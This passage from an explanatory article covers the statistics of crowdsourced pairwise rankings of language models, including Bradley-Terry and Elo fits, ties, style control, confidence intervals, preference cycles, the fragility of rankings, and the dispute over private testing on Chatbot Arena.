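where S is the result (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss), E is the result that the current ratings predict, and K sets the size of the step. A surprising win therefore moves the ratings more than an expected one.

Final Elo ratings depend on the order of the votes. Suppose two models start level, K is 32, and each wins five of ten votes. If A wins the first five and B the last five, B finishes about 50 points ahead, and reversing the order puts A ahead by the same amount. A joint Bradley–Terry fit rates them equal in both cases, because its likelihood depends only on how many votes each model won. Zhao and colleagues chose the joint fit for SciArena for this reason.

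A smaller K reduces the effect of order, but new models take longer to reach their proper rating. Giving recent games more influence makes more sense for chess players, who improve and decline, than for a fixed version of a language model. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of how voters' standards rise, estimates one rating per model over the whole period because the model itself doesn't change.

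### Three ways to treat a tie

The basic Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties, which are common. Of the votes that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* analysed, 18.7% were ties and another 17.0% were for "both bad". Both outcomes were less common among the 20,832 votes that researchers cast in SciArena, at 8% and 3%.

Suppose model A wins 36 votes, model B wins 24 and 40 are ties. Dropping the ties gives A a win rate of 60% and a lead of 70 Elo points. Counting each tie as half a win for each model gives A 56% and a lead of 42.

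The third option is a model that Davidson published in 1970. With d for the gap in scores, it sets the three probabilities in the proportions

A wins : tie : B wins = e^(d/2) : ν : e^(−d/2),

where ν measures how readily people call a tie. For these 100 votes, ν is 1.36 and the gap is again 70 points. With many models and one shared ν, ties also help to place the scores. The formula predicts the most ties between equal models, so a high share of ties pulls two scores together.

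Chatbot Arena counts ties as half wins, but leaving them out makes little difference at the top of its ranking. In November 2026, the leading model scored 1526±10 from 4,273 votes with ties included and 1550±13 from 3,309 votes without them. Its lead over the fourth-place model grew from 19 to 24 points, but the intervals widened by about the same proportion, so dropping ties did not separate the models more clearly.

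How ties are treated matters more for finer questions. Bakshi and colleagues estimated how much more one-sided votes between two versions of the same model are than the models' scores predict. The factor was 1.37 when ties were dropped and 1.19 when they counted as half wins. With Davidson's model, it was 1.21 if "both bad" votes counted as ties and 1.43 if they didn't. Versions of the same model also tied more often than unrelated models, in 44% of votes compared with 35%, so using the same value of Davidson's tie parameter ν for all pairs would not describe them well.

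If "both bad" counts as half a win for each model, like any other tie, the ranking does not distinguish two bad answers from two good ones.

### Several people and careless people

When several people judge the same two answers, the analyst can keep every vote or record only the majority's choice. Recording only the majority's choice makes the gap between models look larger. If votes are independent and each person has a 60% chance of preferring A, a majority of three prefers A 65% of the time, which turns a 70-point gap on the Elo scale into one of 106 points. It also discards information. For two close models, again with independent votes, the majority choice of three people holds only 75% of the information in their separate votes.

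Keeping every vote is therefore usually better for estimating the scores, as long as the confidence interval accounts for people agreeing because they read the same two answers. For a time, Chatbot Arena let several people vote on the same pair of videos in its video rankings. It revealed the models' names after two votes and counted every vote cast before then. It also published a separate ranking based only on votes from the people who had written the prompts. By March 2026, only the person who wrote the prompt could vote.

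Careless voters mostly shrink the rating gaps between models. If a tenth of votes are random, a true win rate of 60% looks like 59%, and a gap of 70 points looks like 63. Someone who recognises a model and always votes for it distorts the ranking more because, unlike random votes, theirs favour a particular model. Arena removes votes from conversations where users try to find out which models are answering, and votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. It also limits how often the most common prompts count, which removes about 10% of votes.

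*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used stricter checks on a small voting site for models that AI agents had trained. A vote counted only if the voter had enough time to read both answers. In the first round, 1,291 of 1,685 votes passed. Voters also saw pairs in which one answer was off-topic, and they chose the on-topic answer in 100 of 102 cases.

A gentler method estimates a reliability k for each voter along with the scores, so that

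logit P(i beats j) = k(s_i − s_j).

A voter who picks at random gets a k near zero and has little influence. But reliability is estimated only from agreement with other voters, so a careful voter with unusual tastes can also get a low k. If four-fifths of voters disliked a friendly tone, the other fifth might get little weight even though they had read every answer carefully.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

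Analysts can also add measured differences between the answers to the formula. Chatbot Arena calls this style control, and Huang and colleagues, who copied its method, say it has been the site's default since May 2025. With length alone, the formula becomes

logit P(i beats j) = s_i − s_j + γz,

where z is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The full version also counts headings, list items and pieces of bold text.

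The fit estimates γ mainly from how a model's results change when its answers are longer or shorter than usual compared with its opponent's. Arena published a value of 0.249 for length in 2024. At that value, if two models are equal, an answer whose z is one standard deviation above zero would win about 56% of the time, as if its model had 43 extra points. The fit attributes this advantage to length and leaves it out of the model's score.

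γ is hard to estimate from a small number of votes. Huang and colleagues got 0.169 in their first round, with an interval that included zero, and 0.394 in their second. In points, the advantage of a longer answer was therefore 29 in one round and 68 in the other. The coefficient also describes an association, as *What Wins a Vote?* stresses. If a model writes more on the prompts it handles best, some of the credit for better answers goes to their length.

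Style control can remove most of a model's lead. In the first round of RSI Arena, NVIDIA's own trained version of its model scored 1,182, and the best version trained by an AI agent scored 1,161. After style control, they scored 1,095 and 1,094. After the second round, people compared the NVIDIA version with that agent's new one in 65 votes, preferring NVIDIA's 39 times and the agent's 18 times. The adjusted scores were still nearly level, at 1,061 and 1,054, because they estimate which answers people would have preferred if both had looked alike.

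Style control may not remove the whole effect of length. Between the two rounds, another agent's model narrowed its adjusted gap to NVIDIA's from 207 points to 35, while its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens (pieces of words). The longer answers may have been that much better, or a single coefficient may not describe the effect of such a large change in length well.

Zhao and colleagues removed formatting before anyone voted by telling the models to write plain text and having another model clean up their answers. This leaves no formatting effect to estimate, but people then judge answers that look different from the ones the models would normally give.

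Other adjustments are less contentious. In March 2026, Chatbot Arena began turning 10% of ordinary chats with one model into comparisons between two. Arena found that these votes favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one the user had been talking to. It now estimates both effects as part of the fit and excludes them from the scores.

### How certain a score is

Because the fit includes so many adjustments, the simple formula for an interval no longer applies exactly. One solution is the bootstrap, in which the analyst draws a new set of votes at random from the real ones, so that some votes appear more than once and others not at all, and fits the scores again. After many repeats, the middle 95% of a model's scores form its interval. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 repeats. SciArena used 100, so each end of an interval depends on only the two or three most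 extreme scores at that end.

Chatbot Arena replaced the bootstrap with a direct formula in July 2025, after checking that the two gave nearly the same intervals. According to LMArena, this and other changes made its software more than 30 times faster.

Both methods normally treat each vote as independent, which makes the intervals too narrow if the same people vote many times. Bakshi and colleagues found 1.71 times as much variance around the fitted win rates as independent votes would produce in Chatbot Arena votes up to August 2024, and 1.13 times as much in votes from 2025. Allowing for this would widen the intervals by about 31% and 6%, respectively. Some of the extra variance may come from the Bradley–Terry model fitting badly rather than from the voters. An analyst can allow for repeat voters by having the bootstrap draw voters at random, each with all their votes, instead of drawing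 single votes.

Since July 2025, Chatbot Arena has also given less weight to comparisons that appear often, so that models with many votes don't dominate the fit. Arena says this widens the intervals. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, the weights would be unnecessary, because the fit would give the right scores on average whichever pairs people compared. The weights matter when a model does better against some opponents than its score predicts, because they make the result depend less on which opponents each model happened to meet.

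### From intervals to ranks

Sorting models by score ranks one above another even if the gap between them is pure noise, so Arena shows a range of possible ranks beside each model. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one more than the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own.

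The leading model in November 2026 had a score interval from 1516 to 1536. Two other models had intervals that reached above 1516, to 1527 and 1517, so the leader's rank could be anything from 1 to 3. Scores in the middle of the table are so close together that an interval of the same width covers many more ranks. A model from Moonshot, with a score of 1485±10, was in 24th place but could have been anywhere from 9th to 50th.

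Two scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. The second and third models scored 1522±5 and 1511±6, and both intervals included 1517. But if the errors are independent, the difference between the scores was about 11±8, which excludes zero.

Arena advises treating two models as tied if their ranges of ranks overlap, which is even more cautious. The first model's range was 1 to 3 and the fourth's was 3 to 10, so this rule counts them as tied, even though the first model's whole interval lay above the fourth's. Some extra caution is sensible when 427 models form 90,951 pairs, but the interval for the gap between two particular models is more useful for choosing between them.

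### Which pair to compare next

A vote between two closely matched models usually gives the most information, because its result is hardest to predict. The information in a vote is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one of the models wins. If one model wins 82% of the time, the median for the Chatbot Arena pairs that Lee studied, each vote gives about 59% as much information about the gap between the models as a vote between equal models, and if it wins 95% of the time, each vote gives about 19% as much.

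Always pairing models with close opponents would create something like the chain of ten models, with precise estimates of the gaps between neighbours but poor estimates of the gap between the top and the bottom. After an initial period of random pairing, RSI Arena sent more votes to pairs of models with close scores, but it also reserved a share of the votes for comparisons with NVIDIA's version, so that a common opponent linked all the models directly. That share was 20% on the last day of the first round.

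Chatbot Arena mostly chooses among public models with equal probability, but it chooses new and leading models more often. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also requires at least one public model in every comparison and two in at least 20% of comparisons. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to enter the ranking. By the simple formula, 1,000 votes give an interval of about ±22 points. That is enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but in November 2026 the 4th- and 24th-ranked models were 22 points apart.

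Bakshi and colleagues note that using past votes to choose the next pair doesn't bias the likelihood, because the choice depends only on votes already in the data. But checking the ranking every day and announcing a winner as soon as two intervals no longer overlap still raises the risk of a false finding.

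## When one score per model misleads

More votes narrow the intervals in a ranking, but they don't correct a wrong assumption behind it. Giving each model a single Bradley–Terry score assumes that the odds of one model beating another depend only on their two scores, that voters broadly want the same things, and that the votes are a fair sample of users' preferences. Researchers have tested all three assumptions, mostly on votes from Chatbot Arena.

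### Comparing a new version with the old one

Bakshi and colleagues tested whether scores predict the odds between closely related models. They used 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at the votes, they labelled each pair of models by how closely the two were related. For each kind of pair, they then estimated a factor k in

logit P(i beats j) = k(s_i − s_j).

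Unrelated models are the reference, with k = 1. A larger k means that votes are more one-sided than the scores predict.

| Relation between the models | Pairs up to 2024 | k up to 2024 (95% interval) | k in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.15 |
| Other models from the same company | 119 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.17 |

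These figures leave out ties. The 2025 data had less than a tenth as many votes. Its three factors together differ significantly from 1, but each is uncertain on its own.

Multiplying the log-odds by 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. For example, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model beat the 8-billion-parameter version in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents imply a rate of 60.3%. With that many votes, chance would typically move the direct figure by only half a percentage point.

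Economists have expected this since 1960, when Gerard Debreu discussed a choice between two recordings of the same piece of music. A listener who compares them notices only the details that differ, so the better recording wins more often than its general appeal would suggest. The same can happen when people compare language models. Suppose two versions of the friendly model B both blame dry air for stale bread, but only one suggests the freezer. Both answers have the same friendly tone, so a voter's feelings about it cancel out and the freezer suggestion decides the vote. In a comparison with the terse model A, those feelings could easily outweigh the freezer suggestion.

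In Thurstone's model, this means the noise in the two impressions is correlated. If the correlation is ρ, the spread of the difference falls from σ√2 to σ√(2(1 − ρ)), and the same gap in quality makes the votes more one-sided. A correlation of 0.47 between versions, with none between unrelated models, would produce the factor of 1.37. Similar wording did predict more one-sided votes. After accounting for it, the family labels explained almost nothing in the 2025 data, but they still mattered in the older data. The votes can't show whether the shared noise arises separately in each vote or comes from lasting differences in taste between voters.

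Correcting for relatedness hardly changed the order of the models. No model moved by more than 8 points and no two related models swapped places, because about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. The odds can therefore be wrong even when the order is sound. Remeli and Hardt also found that rankings from AI comparisons mostly matched rankings by accuracy.

The odds matter more to a developer who wants to know how often users would prefer a new version to the old one. If the new version leads by 35 points, the scores imply a win rate of 55%, which is probably a little too low, and the 45% implied by a 35-point deficit is probably a little too high. Multiplying the gap by 1.37 doesn't reliably correct this. When Bakshi and colleagues applied the factors from the 2024 votes to the 2025 models, the correction tended to overshoot, and they could not establish that it improved the predicted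 win rates.

Comparing the two versions directly avoids the problem, but versions of one model tie so often that collecting 1,000 decisive votes would take about 1,800 votes in total.

### Voters who want different things

Majorities can contradict one another even when every voter is consistent. Suppose the public consists of three equal groups.

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
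|---|---|---|---|
| One third | A | B | C |
| One third | B | C | A |
| One third | C | A | B |

Suppose two thirds of voters prefer model A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts an even split in every pairing, although voters actually split two to one. A developer who replaced A with C, then C with B, then B with A would win two thirds of the comparisons at each release and end up with the original model.

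Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences, established long ago that such cycles are possible. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that cycles in a language model's choices arise in a similar way, because the model switches between several consistent orders.

Cycles don't seem to be a large problem on Chatbot Arena. In an early set of its votes, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other selected model head to head, so no cycle included the top model. Bakshi and colleagues also tried a statistical model that allows cycles. It predicted new votes barely better than the Bradley–Terry model, and it did worse on pairs of language models not in its training data.

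Votes can break the one-score rule without forming a cycle. For example, they would break it if A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, each 60% of the time. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) looked for such mismatches in 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models, and compared them with the mismatches that chance would produce if the rule held. According to Bakshi and colleagues, it found that the real votes violate the rule.

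Pairwise results can also fail to show that users are divided. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank the models from a to f, best to worst, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In another, ten equal groups each have a different order. In both populations, each model beats every model later in the alphabet by 60% to 40%, so a ranking built from pairwise results must be the same for both.

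If people try only the top three models in the ranking a, b, c, d, e, f, everyone in the second population finds their favourite. In the first population, 40% of users see only the three models they like least, and their favourite is ranked last. The Bradley–Terry scores also give the wrong win rates. With equal numbers of votes on every pair, they predict that a beats f about 66% of the time and that each model beats the one ranked just below it about 53% of the time. The higher-ranked model actually wins 60% of the time in every pair.

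Haghtalab and colleagues adapt an idea from research on electing committees, where a large minority should get some of the seats. They call the top k models in a ranking "locally stable" if, for every model outside the top k, no more than 1/k of users prefer that model to every model inside. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c. That is more than a third, so the top three is unstable, and moving f into it would make it stable. They build their ranking in rounds, each time looking for models that suit the users whom the earlier choices served badly.

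They tested it on simulated users, built from the 20 highest-ranked models and the 20 largest categories of prompt in Chatbot Arena data. Each simulated user's ranking of the models was a random variation on the ranking for one category. The Bradley–Terry ranking was unstable at the top four and top five when users in a category had similar tastes, and at the top five when their tastes varied moderately. It was stable when tastes varied widely, because no group was then large and united enough to be shut out. The new rankings were stable in every case.

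The simulation shows that different uses favour different models, but it doesn't show that real voters form such groups. The mathematical guarantee is also much weaker than the simulated results. For a top k chosen on its own, it limits the share of dissatisfied users to about 16/k, so it guarantees nothing when k is 16 or less. A site would also have to ask each participating user for more comparisons as k grows, and choose the pairs based on that user's earlier answers. Someone with a particular use in mind can get much of the benefit more simply from a ranking based on votes on similar prompts. Haghtalab and colleagues mention Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a system that estimates separate scores for each prompt.

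### How two votes changed first place

Even if voters agreed, the ranking would depend on which votes the site happened to collect. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. Trying every set would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence, removed the most influential votes and fitted the scores again to confirm the change. This method can miss a smaller set.

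| Data | Total | Removed to change first place by score | Removed to change first place by interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | not tested |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved one version of GPT-4 ahead of another. In both votes, the version that moved ahead had lost to a much lower-ranked model, one in 43rd place and the other in 45th. A vote changes a model's score roughly in proportion to how far the result departs from the prediction, so surprising results have the most influence. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss changes its score about 19 times as much as a win.

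The last column of the table uses ranks based on confidence intervals, so several models can share first place. Removing 29 votes let another model join the group in first. This is a smaller change than replacing the leader, and on Search Arena it required removing fewer votes.

Rankings should be this fragile when the leaders are nearly tied. Suppose two equally good models are compared 10,000 times, with no ties. By chance, one will typically finish about 100 wins ahead, and removing 100 of its wins, or 1% of the votes, erases the lead. A significant lead takes about 196 more wins than losses, or 2% of the votes. With a million votes, a lead of 0.2% is significant. So the votes aren't necessarily bad just because removing a small percentage of them changes the leader. Removing 17 of nearly 110,000 basketball games also changed the top team, even though those results involve no careless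 voters.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's ranking was more robust because experts judged carefully designed questions. That may have helped, but MT-Bench also included only six models, and a larger gap between the top two would have the same effect. Removing votes at random had much less effect. On Chatbot Arena, the top-scoring model stayed first in 77% of trials after researchers removed 1% of the votes this way, and in the other datasets it stayed first every time.

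The removal test shows whether the result depends on a few particular votes, which a confidence interval can't show. An analyst can then read those votes, and has reason to doubt the result if they seem strange or come from one person.

Cutoffs are fragile too, because a small change can separate two intervals that barely overlap. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) applied a stricter test at a chosen boundary in each ranking, requiring the lower model's whole interval to move above the upper model's. This took about 13 times as many changes on average as swapping the two models' order, but in several datasets it still took changes to no more than 5% of the comparisons.

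### Private tests and uneven exposure

Chatbot Arena's voters and the pairs of models they see change over time, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* points out. Developers also influence which models appear in the ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million votes on 243 models and argued that the site's practices favoured a few large companies. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes in the ranking. Arena also has an interest in the dispute, since it is now a company, valued at $1.7 billion in January 2026, according to Haghtalab and colleagues.

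Singh and colleagues objected mainly to private testing. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 unreleased models from Meta on the site, just before the company released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. A developer who tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high.

Researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to Arena under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer can exploit this noise by submitting both copies and publishing only the higher score.

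With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 27 equally good models will on average score about 2 standard errors, or 13 points, too high, and the best of 50 about 14 points. In its own simulation, Arena found a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it added that the gain disappears as new votes arrive.

Singh and colleagues reported larger gains from their own simulation, about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 from 20 in another. Arena objected that the result depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. By the same arithmetic, a gain of 100 points from 10 versions requires true scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points. That seems large for finalists in a single release, though finalists can differ noticeably. Two versions of a larger Cohere model, both strong candidates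 on internal tests, scored 1,097 and 1,059, a difference of 38 points, give or take 31 if their errors were independent.

Arena regards choosing a better version as a benefit, because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model. New votes won't remove this part of the gain, since voters do prefer the chosen version. But the preference is among these voters on these prompts, and a developer who tests only one version has less chance to exploit it. The ranked version may also differ from the one people can use. LMArena said in April 2025 that the Llama 4 entry had been "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

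The two sides also disagreed about access. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs and concluded that only some developers knew private testing was an option. Arena replied that its rules had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use them, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score and limit the number of private versions, perhaps to three at a time. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena still allows several versions and reports their results privately, but it marks a model's score as preliminary until it has enough votes from after the release. Waiting for these votes does more to reduce the effect of luck than to reduce the advantage of having more versions to choose from.

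Singh and colleagues also found that the site showed some models far more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the daily peak for a model from Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Arena said that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. In principle, extra votes narrow a model's confidence interval without raising its score.

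Extra exposure also gives developers more data. A developer that hosts its own model receives every prompt the site sends to it, and 7.3% of prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Chatbot Arena data. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a version of Llama 3.1. The version trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9%, but scored slightly lower on a general knowledge exam. An AI judged these comparisons on a fixed set of 500 prompts, so Arena rejected the result as evidence about its human votes. The result still suggests that developers can train a model to do better on the site's prompts without making it better in general.

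Retiring models causes a further problem because users' prompts change over time. The share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, but a model retired in 2023 keeps a score based on the old mix. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task, where one kind gradually replaced the other. Retiring one model halfway changed the order of the rest, because its old results still counted but it had no new ones to balance them. The real effect is probably smaller, because the simulated models had extreme strengths and weaknesses. One beat another 90% of the time on one task and 20% on the other.

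### How many false votes a lead can withstand

Some votes may be dishonest, and a site can't be sure that statistical checks will remove them all. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) therefore proposes that when a site claims one model beats another, it also publish how many false votes the claim can withstand.

Their method extends the example of the gambler who stakes a tenth of her money on model A before each vote and declares A the winner when her $1 has grown to $40. A forged vote for A can multiply her money by at most 1.1. If she has $4,000, or 100 times what she needs, the site can state that A is better unless more than 48 votes were forged, because 48 forged votes could multiply her money by at most 1.1^48, or about 97. Changing a genuine vote from a loss to a win has about twice the effect of adding a forged one, so the same surplus protects against only 22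 altered votes. The guarantee holds even if the people behind the false votes watch the published figures and choose when to act.

The claim can withstand more forged votes when the lead is bigger. At a true win rate of 55%, it can withstand close to one more forged vote for every 10 new votes, if the gambler's stake suits the margin. No method could do much better, because after 10,000 votes A would be about 1,000 wins ahead, and about 1,000 forged votes could have created that lead between two equal models.

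In Khosravi and Huo's analysis of 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes, one clearly better model's lead over another would have held up with as many as about 2,000 forged votes. When they tested all pairs at once, they could not confirm that OpenAI's GPT-4o was better than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even assuming every vote was genuine. Their method can also account for private testing, and the evidence required grows only with the logarithm of the number of versions tried.
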